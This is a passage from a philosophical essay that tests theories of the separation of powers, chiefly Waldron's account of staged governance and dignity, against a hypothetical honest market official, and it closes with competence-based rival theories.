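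Madison's phrase "the very definition of tyranny" is harder to dismiss. He applied it to any accumulation of all three powers in the same hands, whether one person, a few or many held them, and whether they inherited power, appointed themselves or were elected. He did not require that they rule cruelly. In the next sentence he writes of a mixture of powers with "a dangerous tendency to such an accumulation", as though the accumulation were itself the evil and not merely a step towards it. Taken literally, his definition makes the honest market official a tyrant even when she acts well.

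But defining joined powers as tyranny does not show what is wrong with them. If "tyranny" means only that one person holds all three powers, the trader can agree that he lives under a tyranny and still wonder what he has lost by it. If the word also means cruel or lawless rule, then joining the powers is not by definition tyranny, and Madison needs evidence that it leads to tyranny. His sentence sounds conclusive partly because readers associate "tyranny" with cruel rule, even when the word is used only to describe an arrangement of offices.

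Madison's other writing suggests that he had the consequences in mind. In *Federalist* No. 48, he quoted Thomas Jefferson's complaint that Virginia's legislature had gathered all the powers to itself. Jefferson also called this concentration the definition of despotic government, and said it should be feared because 173 despots would be as oppressive as one. Madison added that "parchment barriers", meaning written limits with nothing to enforce them, would not stop a legislature from encroaching on the other departments.

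His solution appears in *Federalist* No. 51, and it is an argument about motives:

1. Officials tend to extend their power, and written limits alone will not stop them.
2. Officials will resist encroachment if they have both the legal means and a personal motive to do so.
3. If an official's own ambition depends on the powers of his office, he has a motive to defend them.
4. Therefore the constitution should give each department the means of defence and tie its members' ambitions to its powers.

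Madison summed this up by saying that ambition must counteract ambition. He assumes that the departments ought to be distinct and explains how to keep them so. His argument does not apply to a ruler without ambition. Madison came close to saying this when he wrote that if angels governed men, neither external nor internal controls on government would be necessary.

That sentence is about controls, so he could consistently have held that angels should still make rules before applying them and hold hearings before punishing anyone, but he gave no reason for thinking so. The definition is the only one of his arguments that passes the test, and it passes because he didn't explain in it what is bad about joined powers.

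### Rousseau and Kant on confusing the functions

In a passage from *The Social Contract* (1762) that Waldron quotes, Jean-Jacques Rousseau first argued for joining the powers, on the grounds that whoever makes a law knows better than anyone how to execute and interpret it. The market official could claim the same knowledge when she tells the trader that she meant all scales. Rousseau still thought a government that joined the powers was defective, because "things which should be distinguished are confounded".

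His reason was that the two jobs require different kinds of attention. Lawmakers should look at matters from a general standpoint, while people who execute laws have to deal with particular cases. Someone who does both will let particular cases influence the laws they make. An official who has spent an afternoon arguing with one stubborn trader may remember him when she drafts next year's rule, and so write a poor rule for everyone else, even if she has no private interest in the matter.

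Rousseau's argument therefore applies to many honest rulers to whom Locke's does not. Whether it survives the test depends on how competent we assume the ruler to be. Rousseau ended the chapter by saying that a people of gods would govern itself democratically, meaning that it would both make and execute its own laws. So he apparently believed that beings who could hold both standpoints without confusing them would lose nothing by combining the functions. He objected to the confusion because it produces bad laws, which gives the distinction instrumental value.

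Immanuel Kant came nearest to an argument that does not depend on any failing in the ruler. In section 45 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he compared the three powers to the three propositions of a practical syllogism, a piece of reasoning that moves from a general rule to what is right in a particular case. The legislature supplies the major premise, which is the law. The executive supplies the minor premise, which brings conduct under the law, and the judge supplies the conclusion. For the market it would go like this:

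- Major premise: Every scale on a stall must carry this year's seal.
- Minor premise: This trader's scale is on a stall and carries last year's seal.
- Conclusion: This trader has broken the rule and owes the fine.

The match with actual offices is loose, since deciding whether the scale falls under the rule is usually a court's job as much as an inspector's. The main idea does not depend on it. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that the general proposition in a syllogism cannot also be the step that brings a particular case under it, and that in the same way the lawmaker should not also execute his own will. His reasoning can be put as follows:

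1. The state may rightfully coerce a person only by applying a general public law to him.
2. Applying a general law to a person requires steps that are distinct from the law itself.
3. A ruler who runs these steps together acts on his own will and merely calls it law.
4. Therefore a ruler who runs them together has no right to coerce anyone, even if he does what a good law would have required.

Kant thought that even a kind ruler was a despot if he treated the public will as his private will. He described paternal government, in which a ruler treats citizens as children, as the most despotic kind. He also did not base the need for a state on the fact that people are violent. He argued in section 44 that without public law, even good-natured people would each do what seemed right to them, and nobody would be secure against anyone else's opinion. A ruler who does what seems right to her without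 going through public law leaves her subjects in much the same position.

The syllogism therefore passes the trustworthy-ruler test, which the protective arguments fail. The honest official wrongs the trader if she fines him before there is any rule, or changes the rule's meaning when she hears his appeal, even if the fine is sensible. But the syllogism does not show that three people must do the three jobs. One person can think through all three propositions in order, as people do whenever they apply a rule. An official who posts the rule in March and decides by its words in July has kept the three propositions separate, although she holds every office. Kant allowed that a monarch could govern in the spirit of a representative system, and cited Frederick II of Prussia, who had at least said that he was only the first servant of the state.

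Kant needed a further argument to show that the lawmaker and the executive must be different persons, and he gave it in section 49. The ruler who executes the law is subject to it, so someone else must oblige him to obey it. If he were also the legislator, he would be obliging himself. Hobbes had started from a similar thought but concluded that the sovereign is free of his own laws. Neither conclusion follows if a law binds its maker until he openly repeals it. The official may rewrite the seal rule for next year, but she still has to decide this trader's appeal under the old one.

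## Waldron's argument for governing in distinct stages

Kant's syllogism explains why a ruler should post a rule before fining anyone under it, but it allows one person to do both. Waldron's fuller argument, in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, has two parts. The first is articulated governance, the idea that power should reach a person only through an orderly series of stages. The second is the integrity of each function, the idea that people doing legislative, executive or judicial work should follow that work's own standards, undistorted by the aims of the other two. The two parts depend on each other, since a hearing does little to protect the trader if the judge has already taken instructions from the inspector.

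### How a policy becomes a fine

Waldron says he counts ten parts in the route from a policy to an act against a particular person. He does not number them, and he thinks the exact number is unimportant. The table divides his account into ten parts and applies it to the seal rule.

| Stage | In the market | What it gives the trader |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone in government identifies a kind of action the state may want to take | The council considers fining people for unreliable scales | Nobody has him in mind |
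| 2. Lawmakers debate it as general policy | Councillors ask whether seals would help, and which scales need them | A chance to point out that some scales only weigh deliveries |
| 3. Representatives settle the wording and vote | They adopt the words "every scale on a stall" | Fixed words that he can hold officials to |
| 4. Government tells the public and the agencies | The council posts the rule in March | Notice |
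| 5. People absorb the rule and plan around it | He gets a seal, or moves the scale off the stall | Time to adjust, and a choice of how to comply |
| 6. Agencies plan inspection and enforcement | Inspectors add seals to their usual rounds | Inspections that follow a plan |
| 7. A dispute or an alleged violation arises | In July an inspector finds last year's seal | A definite allegation about something he did |
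| 8. The agency decides whether to bring a case | It charges him or lets him off with a warning | A chance to settle the matter early |
| 9. A court hears argument about the facts and the rule | He explains what the scale is for and disputes what the rule covers | A hearing |
| 10. The court decides, and officials enforce its order | He pays the fine or goes home | No penalty until someone has answered his arguments |

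For most traders, the process ends at the fifth stage, when they read the rule and buy a seal. Waldron calls this stage internalisation. People adjust their plans to the new rule before anyone enforces it. If an inspector later accuses a trader of breaking the rule, he has already had time to change how he runs his stall to comply with it.

Waldron calls the later stages points of access, where a person can enter the process and try to affect it. The trader can argue about policy at the second stage, about whether his case is worth pursuing at the eighth, and about facts and meaning at the ninth. The official who wrote her rule at eight in the morning and imposed a fine at noon almost eliminated the fifth stage. She also merged the third and ninth stages, because by deciding the appeal according to what she remembered intending, she was still settling the rule's wording during the hearing.

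Waldron says the rule of law fails seriously whenever officials omit one of these steps or blur two of them. This claim is too strong for some steps. Inspectors who never planned their rounds would do their job badly, but the trader could hardly complain that they had wronged him in the way they would by denying him notice or a hearing.

### Why a deserved thrashing needs the stages

In Waldron's version of the Voltaire story, Voltaire deserves his thrashing from the nobleman's lackeys, but it must still come after a statute, a hearing and a formal decision about the sentence. Each stage would benefit Voltaire even though he is guilty. If a statute had threatened a thrashing for what he did, he could have decided not to do it. At a hearing, his accusers would have had to tell him what he had done wrong and listen to his reply. A formal decision about the sentence would have settled how and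 when he would be thrashed, instead of leaving that to the lackeys' mood.

A sceptic will say that we want a statute and a hearing only because we are seldom sure who deserves what. The defence of the statute is convincing, since without one even a man who certainly deserves his beating has lost the chance to avoid it. The defence of the hearing is less convincing. If everyone knows that Voltaire is guilty and what his sentence should be, nothing he says can change the result. The hearing then has a point only if he is owed an accusation that he can answer, whether or not his answer succeeds.

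The stages slow the state down and channel what it does, so that Voltaire, or anyone else, can intervene along the way. Waldron denies that their purpose is to limit government. The state may end up thrashing Voltaire just as hard as it would without them.

### The integrity of each function

Suppose the council, the inspectorate and the court each considered whether to fine this trader, and all three agreed to do it. Their agreement would satisfy the requirements of checks and balances. But Waldron would still object, because the council should have been thinking about scales in general, not about the trader. He says a function is contaminated when considerations that belong to another function affect how people perform it.

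Bills of attainder are statutes that punish particular people without a trial. Madison was alarmed when state legislatures passed such bills after the American Revolution, putting individuals out of business or confiscating their estates, and Article I of the Constitution forbids them. Waldron objects to them partly because the legislature takes over a court's work. He adds that it also leaves its own work undone, because nobody has debated in general terms whether the state should be able to confiscate estates, and for what reasons.

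In the Soviet Union, powerful officials telephoned judges to influence their decisions, a practice known as "telephone justice". The accused still appeared in court and a judge pronounced judgment, so all the stages took place. But the accused's arguments could not affect the result, because an official who never heard them had decided the case.

Judges can also adopt the executive's outlook without a telephone call. During the Second World War, the British Home Secretary detained Robert Liversidge without trial under a regulation that required "reasonable cause" to believe he had hostile associations. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942), most of the Law Lords declined to examine whether the minister's cause was reasonable. Lord Atkin dissented and complained of judges who were "more executive minded than the executive". Waldron expects judges to weigh the needs of a country at war against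 liberty according to law, and thinks they fail when they simply dismiss challenges to the executive.

Judicial lawmaking is a harder case, because common law systems depend on it. When a court creates a new rule while deciding a dispute, it applies the rule to people who acted before the rule existed and so had no notice of it or time to adjust. Waldron says this difficulty may be unavoidable but surmountable. He points to American courts' efforts to contain it, as in *Teague v. Lane* (1989), where the Supreme Court held that a prisoner could not benefit from a ruling made after his conviction became final.

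Waldron finds it harder to say how the other branches contaminate executive work, since the executive is usually the one encroaching. He offers two examples that he admits are imperfect. Generals complain that nobody can hold hearings on a battlefield, and officials who should be planning how to carry out a policy can get stuck debating its merits. In both, protecting the integrity of the executive's function makes the executive more effective, which again shows that Waldron's aim is not simply to restrain power.

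### Rules written by agencies

Waldron thinks the separation of powers, as a political principle, allows Congress to delegate lawmaking to executive agencies, although some American lawyers hold that Congress may not do so. In his view, the principle requires a distinct legislative stage wherever rules are made. An agency that writes rules should therefore use separate processes for writing them, enforcing them and deciding cases, and perhaps different staff for each. For example, a market inspectorate could have a committee that drafts general rules after consulting traders, inspectors who play no part in the drafting, and a panel that hears appeals.

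Waldron repeated his argument in *Political Political Theory* (2016), and reviewers of that book found his treatment of agencies weak. Law & Liberty's *Theory Comes Down to Earth* says he is too optimistic about separating functions inside bodies that are notorious for combining them. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *Democracy’s IKEA*, calls the passage on the administrative state "thin and dismissive", and notes that agencies probably do far more legislating than the federal courts, whose power to strike down statutes Waldron criticises at length. Waldron does give agencies very little space, and he offers no evidence that internal divisions hold up. His standard is still specific enough to use, because we can ask whether the people who drafted a rule were also handling a particular firm's case at the time.

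### The argument in three premises

Waldron says that power is exercised more respectfully when it proceeds in an orderly sequence, but he does not set out the reasoning as a formal argument. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. Respect requires the state to address people as able to follow rules and to contest how officials apply them.
2. The state can address people in this way only if it makes rules, decides cases and enforces decisions in distinct stages.
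3. The stages keep their integrity only if different institutions carry them out.
4. Therefore respect requires different institutions for the different stages.

The first premise is attractive, but Waldron does little to justify it. Juliette Roussin (2017), in *An Obsolete Separation of Powers?*, complains that he often mentions the principles behind the institutions he discusses only superficially and without much justification. Her complaint applies here because he says the stages embody liberty, dignity and respect but doesn't explain what dignity is or why it calls for these stages in particular.

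The premise also needs a limit. A council that puts up a wall to keep carts out of the market is not addressing anybody as a follower of rules, but it insults no one. The premise is most plausible when the state punishes people or takes their property, because the state is then blaming them or making a demand on them. This limit bears on the legal scholar Eoin Carolan's argument, in *Revitalising the social foundations of the separation of powers?*, that the traditional model assumes government acts through formal law. Much modern power is discretionary or passes through political parties. If the council allots stalls as it pleases, or a party leader speaks privately to the inspectors, there may be no rule for the trader to follow or contest. Waldron could reply that this is a fault in such arrangements, but he would then be condemning a large part of modern government and would need to say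 how much of it can be brought under rules.

The second premise follows partly from the meaning of the words. People can follow a rule only if it exists before they act, and they can effectively contest a penalty only if the hearing comes before enforcement. This establishes the order of rule, conduct, accusation, hearing and penalty, but not all ten stages. In particular, it does not show that elected representatives must debate the rule, because a trader can follow and contest a rule that a monarch wrote.

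One of Huq's two objections to this premise is that many official acts do not fit one category, such as a tax provision aimed at a few transactions or a judge's reading that transforms a statute. These acts are hard for anyone who must label every act, but Waldron can treat both as cases where one function may have contaminated another. The tax provision may be a general policy that happens to affect few people, or it may be a bill of attainder in disguise, and we cannot tell which from the label "tax law".

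Huq also argues that the stages may be useful without being necessary, because other arrangements can also slow the making of coercive rules and open it to the public. His examples are British commissions of inquiry, federalism, and the American "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes comments before adopting it. The last example supports Waldron, since it is a legislative stage of the kind he wants inside an agency. The others slow government without putting its acts in the right order. Even after a commission might have studied scales for two years, an inspector could still fine the trader under a rule that nobody had posted.

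Huq's worry about excess is better founded. He warns that too many veto points lead to paralysis, which leads people to demand a strongman. Not all of Waldron's stages are vetoes, since a court that clears one trader leaves the seal rule in force. But the stages take time, and a council facing a flood cannot wait for traders to absorb a rule about evacuating the market. Waldron allows for this when he says that law should authorise government action in advance unless there is very good reason to the contrary.

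### Could one disciplined ruler keep the stages apart?

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Each Diplock judge kept two jobs distinct, and Hobbes's sovereign could do something similar with all the powers of government. At her best, the market official seems to complete every stage herself. She drafts the seal rule in January after listening to traders, with no case in front of her. She posts it in March and inspects in June by a fixed plan. In July she hears the trader's appeal, reads the rule as a stranger would, and gives him written reasons.

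Under the trustworthy-ruler test, we can stipulate that such a ruler never slips, so Waldron's worry that she will does not count against her here. The third premise therefore needs support from the nature of the work.

Waldron comes closer to such support when he discusses mentality. He thinks it is hard for legislators to stay focused on general questions, and harder still when people who spend their days on individual cases join them. Carolan cites a stronger version of this argument by the political scientist Maxwell Cameron, who argued in *Strong Constitutions* (2013) that separate institutions are a necessary "socio-cognitive foundation" for government by rules. If Cameron is right, even honest people need separate institutions to think in the ways the different functions require. This is still a claim about how people's minds work, so it would not apply to a ruler who could change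 her way of thinking at will.

Carolan also points out that an institution that needs help from others has to explain itself to them. This makes it harder to target a group secretly and lets other bodies correct mistakes. The official who holds every job has nobody she must persuade. In the example she publishes her reasons anyway, but the arrangement of offices does not require her to.

Another reason for separate stages is that they need different participants. Waldron describes the legislative stage as a debate among assembled representatives, and one person cannot be an assembly, however disciplined she is. Kavanagh likewise holds that no single way of making decisions suits every task, because general rules need a representative body that deliberates, while disputes need an independent one. This reason does not depend on anyone's weakness, but it mainly supports separating the assembly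 from everyone else and does not explain why the inspector should not hear the appeal.

By the time the official hears the trader's appeal, she has already concluded that he probably broke the rule, or she would not have fined him. Kavanagh notes that a body reviewing its own decisions may become biased or self-interested. Without that bias, the trader can still change the official's mind, but, as Locke complained, he has nobody else to appeal to. Whether he has lost anything depends on what the first premise means by contesting a decision. If it means appealing to somebody other than the person who made the decision, respect requires a separate judge. The honest official can provide what respect requires herself if it only means having one's arguments fairly considered.

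Waldron does not say which of these he means, and his wording is looser than the third premise. He asks for institutional separation "as far as possible", and for separate staff only "perhaps". His argument therefore supports distinct stages more firmly than distinct institutions. Moving from distinct stages to distinct institutions is reasonable for human rulers, but if a ruler never slips, the case for it is strongest between accusing someone and judging him.

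Separate institutions do not guarantee integrity either. Carolan describes how Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges, which removed 274 of them and left hundreds of vacancies for a new National Judicial Office to fill. The measure was general in form and followed the required procedures. The European Commission persuaded the EU's Court of Justice that it was unlawful age discrimination, but the government still remade the judiciary. Carolan takes this as a failure of formal thinking about the separation of powers. Waldron's idea of integrity explains the fault better than a formal test does, because lawmakers who choose a retirement age to get rid of sitting judges are not doing legislative work. However, a reader could not detect that purpose from the statute alone, which gives only the new age.

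### Is this only the rule of law under another name?

Waldron's stages include so much of the rule of law that the separation of powers may seem to add nothing to it. Waldron's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Rule of Law*, divides that ideal into formal principles, such as generality, clarity and publicity, and procedural principles about how officials administer the rules. The procedural principles already require courts and an independent judiciary, so a critic could say that anyone who accepts them has accepted the valuable part of that separation.

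Waldron answers that the separation of powers and the rule of law overlap but differ. A government with perfectly separate branches can pass laws so vague, or change them so often, that nobody can plan around them. This violates the rule of law but leaves the separation of functions intact. Separation also requires some things that clear rules and fair courts do not ensure, such as a legislature that debates matters in general terms and an executive with room to plan. Waldron concedes that the rule of law comes close to raising the same concerns.

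The concession does little damage to Waldron's argument. If distinct stages are part of living under law, then separation has constitutive value, and the fact that it belongs to a larger whole is no objection to it. The critic does limit what Waldron can claim, though, because Waldron gives no reason to value the stages in a place where nobody cares about being ruled by law.

### Do elections make the stages unnecessary?

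Waldron argues that even a leader chosen in free and fair elections has to put her policies through the stages one after another before they affect anyone, however legitimate her authority. A mayor who won election on a promise to clean up the market would still need to go through a council debate and an appeals panel before acting, even if she thought the voters' approval made them unnecessary.

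He states this more than he argues for it, but the table of stages supplies the argument. An election can show that people want honest scales, but the trader can't learn from it in advance which scales need a seal, and it can't establish what he used his own scale for. At most, it completes part of the second and third stages. Even if the mayor had promised to shut down this particular trader's stall and every voter had approved, the electorate would have passed a bill of attainder, with no rule for the trader to follow and no hearing.

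The mayor may still win the argument in practice. Carolan thinks that in democratic politics, a body that claims a special function will rarely prevail over someone who claims to speak for the people. His prediction is about which claim persuades the public, so it could be true even if the trader is right that he deserved a hearing.

### Is the principle obsolete?

Waldron doubts that modern states can live up to his principle. He grants that Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two legal scholars who consider the separation of powers outdated, may be right about its prospects. But he thinks the principle is still worth understanding, even if only "elegiacally", because people should know what they have lost.

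Roussin finds this a curious attitude in a book that aims to reconnect political philosophy with real institutions. She argues that if parties and agencies now cut across the three functions, Waldron should have proposed arrangements that keep the spirit of the old principle under those conditions. He does so only in his brief remarks on agencies. Others have found his picture useful without sharing his pessimism. Levy, in *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022), acknowledges a debt to Waldron for his image of what the separation of powers is and means.

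An arrangement can be good even if we can no longer have it, so the charge of nostalgia does not refute the claim about value. The charge does matter to a town deciding how to run its market next year. But posting rules early and hearing people before fining them are easy, and changes in modern government have not made them impossible. Waldron's pessimism is more warranted about the integrity of the stages, which depends on what officials have in mind while they do each job.

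## Dignity, and what kind of value the separation has

Waldron does not explain dignity in his essay on the separation of powers, but he does in two lectures (Waldron 2009), where he describes it as a high rank that everyone now holds. The word used to refer to the standing of nobles and office-holders. He argues that modern societies extended something like this standing to ordinary people instead of abolishing it.

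One of his examples is Isabel, Countess of Rutland. In 1606, officers in London stopped her coach, arrested her over a debt of £1,000, and held her for seven or eight days until she paid. The Star Chamber ruled the arrest unlawful, partly because of her dignity and partly because it presumed that a countess owned enough land to cover her debts. A commoner had no such protection then, but now nobody goes to prison for debt. At the other extreme, the authorities controlled some people by force alone. In ancient Athens, for instance, courts took slaves' evidence under torture.

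In this debate, dignity means the standing of a person who can understand a rule, apply it to their own conduct, and answer a charge of breaking it. Waldron's *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012) adds self-control and a good sense of one's own interests. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, and so easier to use. In 2008, the Supreme Court of Canada stopped using human dignity as its test for discrimination because it found the idea abstract and "confusing and difficult to apply". It is much easier to find out whether a trader had notice of a rule and a chance to reply.

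### Following a rule

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller linked dignity to government by rules in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He held that laws should be general, public, prospective, intelligible, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and that officials should act as the published laws say. He called these eight principles the inner morality of law. He thought rulers who kept to them would find it harder to commit injustice, which is a claim about consequences. But he also thought that anyone who governs by rules is committed to seeing people as responsible agents who can understand and follow rules. Punishing someone under a secret or retroactive law was therefore "an affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent", whatever the consequences.

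Waldron connects Fuller's idea with what the legal scholars Henry Hart and Albert Sacks called self-application, in which people read the published rules and adjust their own behaviour without waiting for an official to force them. He contrasts this with herding cows with a cattle prod. He thinks people can apply even a vague rule to themselves. A law could tell drivers to slow down by 15 miles per hour when they can see less than a hundred metres, or it could tell them to drive at a reasonable speed in fog. Waldron says drivers under the vaguer law have "the dignity of judges", because they have to decide what is reasonable.

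People can apply the law to their own conduct only if functions are separated to some degree, because a trader cannot apply a rule that an official makes up while inspecting his stall. But a single official who posts a clear rule and keeps to it can satisfy everything on Fuller's list, which includes very little about courts.

### Answering a charge

Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, criticises Fuller and other theorists for this omission. He says that when people demand the rule of law, they usually want courts and hearings. Pakistanis demanded it when an unelected government tried to dismiss many judges, and so did lawyers who wanted hearings for the detainees at Guantánamo Bay. He argues that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house because the person has a point of view on the matter, and that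 a hearing respects people as "beings capable of explaining themselves".

Waldron lists ten things that government should provide before it imposes a penalty, a stigma or a serious loss on anyone. He does not divide them by whether they require a separate judge, so the table shows which of them an honest official could provide if she had written the rule and brought the charge herself.

| What Waldron's list requires | Could the honest official provide it? |
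|---|---|
| A lawyer and time to prepare; being present; confronting witnesses; presenting evidence; arguing about the law; reasons that respond to the arguments | Yes, by following a set procedure |
| An impartial tribunal that decides on the evidence and arguments | Partly: she may be unbiased, but she is a party to the dispute |
| An assurance that someone properly supervised the gathering of evidence | Partly: she would be supervising herself |
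| A trained judge who is independent of other agencies | No |
| An appeal to a higher tribunal | No, if she has the last word |

The first row contains six of the ten requirements, including most of those that let the trader explain himself. The other four are harder to defend under the trustworthy-ruler test, since people usually want independent judges and appeals to protect against pressure and mistakes. Waldron connects dignity mainly with the way a court listens to the parties. He also says that a court has a triangular structure, with two opposing parties and a separate officer above them, but he considers this less important than the listening.

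Jerry Mashaw, an American legal scholar, built a theory of due process on dignity in *Due Process in the Administrative State* (1985). In a review of the book, Cass (1986) explains that Mashaw set his theory against the "model of competence" that the US Supreme Court had adopted in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), under which the best procedure minimises the cost of mistakes. Under that model, a ruler who made no mistakes would have no reason to hold hearings. Mashaw thought that due process protects something more basic, the conditions people need for "moral agency and self-respect". In his view, officials should make decisions in a transparent, rational and consistent way, and nobody should use state power to subject one person to another's will.

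Mashaw's theory passes the trustworthy-ruler test, but it does not require functions to be separated everywhere. He thought four kinds of process could be legitimate: negotiation if the parties really consent, voting if everyone can take part, administration if it is rational and efficient, and adjudication if it is fair. The market official might qualify as a rational and efficient administrator. Mashaw admitted he had no formula for weighing one claim to respect against another. A court hearing does not always show people more respect than a majority vote, because voting also treats them as able to govern themselves. Cass thinks the least successful part of the book is Mashaw's attempt to turn the theory into rules for judges.

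### A hearing before the author of the rule

One dignity claim requires separate functions, even when the hearing is fair. Suppose the market official gives the trader a lawyer, plenty of time and a patient hearing. The trader argues that "every scale on a stall" cannot include a scale that no customer uses, because every other rule in the market concerns sales to customers. The official agrees that this is the best reading of her words. But she wrote the rule and can change it whenever she likes, so she declares that it now covers all scales, and she fines him.

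The judge has broken Fuller's principle that laws should be prospective, since the trader followed the rule as it stood. If she says instead that she likes him and will read the rule his way this time, he pays nothing, but he has a different complaint, which is that he won only as a favour. Waldron distinguishes arguments about what the law is from arguments about what it ought to be, the kind people make when they lobby a legislature. When the judge can rewrite the rule during the hearing, every argument of the first kind becomes one of the second, so the trader is asking for a better rule even though he thinks he is claiming a right.

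This lowers his standing even when he wins, because he has to ask for a favour and cannot insist on it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Waldron quotes, described a right as something a person can insist on "without embarrassment or shame".

Separate judges can also surprise people. Waldron concedes that allowing arguments about the meaning of the law makes it less predictable, because a court may accept a reading that few people expected. He thinks this tension within the rule of law is largely unavoidable. Still, a separate judge has to justify her reading by the words of the rule and the rest of the law, and cannot just say she has decided to change the rule. In common law systems, where judges make some law, the difference is only a matter of degree.

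The honest official can avoid this problem, like the one Montesquieu saw in a judge who is also the legislator, by changing her rules only for future cases. The trader's dignity therefore requires the official to keep lawmaking out of the hearing. It requires a different judge only if the official cannot do this reliably, or if having a right means that someone else can hold her to it.

### Raz's sharp knife

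All of this assumes that the rule of law is worth having for reasons besides its usefulness. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz challenged that assumption in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977). He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife. A good knife needs to be sharp, whether its owner uses it to slice bread or to stab someone. Similarly, laws need to be clear, public and stable to guide people, whatever the rulers want people to do. Raz thought that a regime with racial segregation could in principle follow the rule of law better than Western democracies do.

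If Raz is right, separation could be part of the rule of law and still be valuable only as a means to other ends. For example, he included independent judges among his principles of the rule of law, but as Waldron notes, he often justified such principles by the need for law to guide people. The law can guide people only if judges apply it correctly. An official who always applied her own rules correctly would meet that need without an independent judge.

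The usual reply is that a rule, unlike a knife, works only through the understanding of the people it guides, so governing by rules expresses respect for their ability to understand. According to *Thinking About the Rule of Law*, Law & Liberty's review of Waldron's collected essays, Waldron holds that the rule of law is not neutral and that it expresses a commitment to the dignity of human agency. Raz accepted part of this, writing that deliberately violating the rule of law violates human dignity, because respecting people means treating them as able to plan their future. But he thought that following the rule of law mainly avoids harms that law itself makes possible, and deserves no more credit than that.

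The reply is weak if it relies only on rule-following. Waldron reports that the legal philosopher Jules Coleman denied that guiding people's actions necessarily expresses respect for their dignity. A bank robber who announces that he will shoot anyone who moves has given his hostages a clear rule in advance, and they apply it to themselves. He uses their ability to understand him but does not respect them.

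However, the robber does not give his hostages a hearing, so a hostage accused of moving cannot argue that what he did does not count as moving. This suggests that the ability to answer a charge is a better basis for the reply to Raz. Hearings slow the law down and, on Waldron's own account, make it less predictable, so they are not just a way of making the law better at guiding people. They make more sense as something officials owe to the person in front of them.

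A government can follow the rule of law and still be a bad one. A court could give a man a patient hearing and then convict him, correctly under the law, of sitting on a bench reserved for another race. The court would have treated him better than a policeman who beat him on the spot, but the law he broke would still be an insult to him. The reply to Raz shows only that the rule of law has some value apart from its uses, and the injustice of a wicked law can easily outweigh that value.

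### Final, constitutive or expressive value

Waldron's claim about separation could be a claim about final, constitutive or expressive value. Something has expressive value when it is valuable because of the attitude it conveys. For example, people value a handshake or an apology because it shows how someone regards them.

Waldron values the separation for its place in something larger. He says that the difference between judging and legislating is important for the rule of law, and that the integrity of each function matters precisely because the three have to fit into one scheme of government. Some of his phrases also suggest that the separation has final value. He says that the distinctions between the functions matter "in and of themselves", and that any checking between the branches is a side benefit of a separation set up on "intrinsic grounds", but in these passages he is contrasting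 what the functions are with how useful they are for restraining one another.

The expressive reading has some support too. Waldron says that power is exercised "more respectfully" when it proceeds in stages, and Fuller wrote that a ruler who applies secret laws conveys indifference to people's powers of self-determination. But while Waldron suggests that dividing power among several offices may have "purely symbolic" value, he does not say this about the separation of functions.

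The value of the separation cannot lie only in the respect it expresses. Under Soviet telephone justice, a trial might still have conveyed respect to spectators who didn't know that an official had phoned the judge. A hearing conveys respect honestly only if it gives the accused a real chance to answer the charge. What a procedure conveys also varies with local custom. In a town where people considered it an honour for the mayor to judge them personally, the expressive reading would support letting her judge cases under rules she had made.

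Waldron's text best supports the constitutive reading. He says that to insist on being ruled by law is, "among other things", to insist on a process with distinct lawmaking, adjudication and enforcement. This fits his view that leaving out a stage is itself a failure of the rule of law. On this reading, dignity explains why the rule of law is good, and a real hearing expresses respect because it gives people what their dignity requires. The dignity argument supports separating the author of a rule from the judge much more strongly than it supports separating the legislature from the executive. Waldron has to defend the second separation mainly on the ground that each branch does its own work better.

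Some of the value that the separation of powers has beyond preventing abuse is still instrumental, though people often call all of it "value in itself". Three months' notice lets a trader shop around for a cheap seal, and he would want that even under a perfectly trustworthy official. If she could give him the same convenience by sending him a personal reminder and paying for the seal, that would answer this argument for the separation, but not his complaint that he could only ask her for a favour at the hearing.

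## Rival accounts that rest on competence, coordination or self-government

A town might take appeals away from the market official because she is good at spotting dishonest scales but bad at reading rules, while a local lawyer is the reverse. That reason doesn't depend on anyone's dignity. Some writers base their theory of the separation of powers on reasons like this, and others on the idea that people should govern themselves. They agree with Waldron that separation does more than prevent abuse, but disagree about what else it does, and so about what would change if an AI system outperformed every human official.

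### The body best suited to the task

The British constitutional theorist N.W. Barber offers the simplest of these theories. In *Prelude to the Separation of Powers* (2001), he argues that the core of every version of the doctrine is "the efficient allocation of function to form". "Form" means an institution's make-up and how it works, and "efficient" means well matched, not necessarily cheap or quick. Kavanagh lists features that affect the match, such as an institution's members, resources, access to information and way of reaching decisions. A large elected assembly is suited to making general rules because it hears from many kinds of people, but two hundred people cannot sensibly question one trader about his scale.

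This theory explains why it matters which body holds which power, and the fear of concentrated power does not. Kavanagh points out that if spreading power were the only aim, we could hand out powers at random. A town could draw lots among three boards, so that one wrote the rules for fish stalls, fined cheesemongers and heard greengrocers' appeals, while the other two took the remaining jobs. No board would have much power, but nobody would think the arrangement sensible.

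The argument from competence can be set out like this:

1. Making rules, carrying them out and deciding cases require different skills and procedures.
2. No single institution is the best at all three.
3. Each task should go to the institution that does it best.
4. Therefore different institutions should do the three tasks.

The second premise is a claim about the institutions we happen to have. If one AI system drafted clearer rules than any council, planned better inspections than any agency and judged appeals more accurately than any court, then by the third premise it should do all three jobs. The economic case for sharing out work, even when one party is better at all of it, depends on that party having limited time. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave him the typing because she has only so many hours in the day. An AI system is less limited in this way because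 it can run in many copies at once.

Even the best system will make some mistakes that a worse one would catch. That is a good reason to get a second opinion, but it could come from another system that also makes, enforces and interprets the law.

### Institutions that have to work together

Kavanagh accepts much of this. She says nobody wants to go back to a single ruler who makes every decision, partly because of the danger of abuse and the need for different procedures, but also because we care whether the right body made a decision as well as whether the decision was right. An elected assembly has the standing to settle public policy because it answers to voters. A sensible seal rule could therefore still be made by the wrong body.

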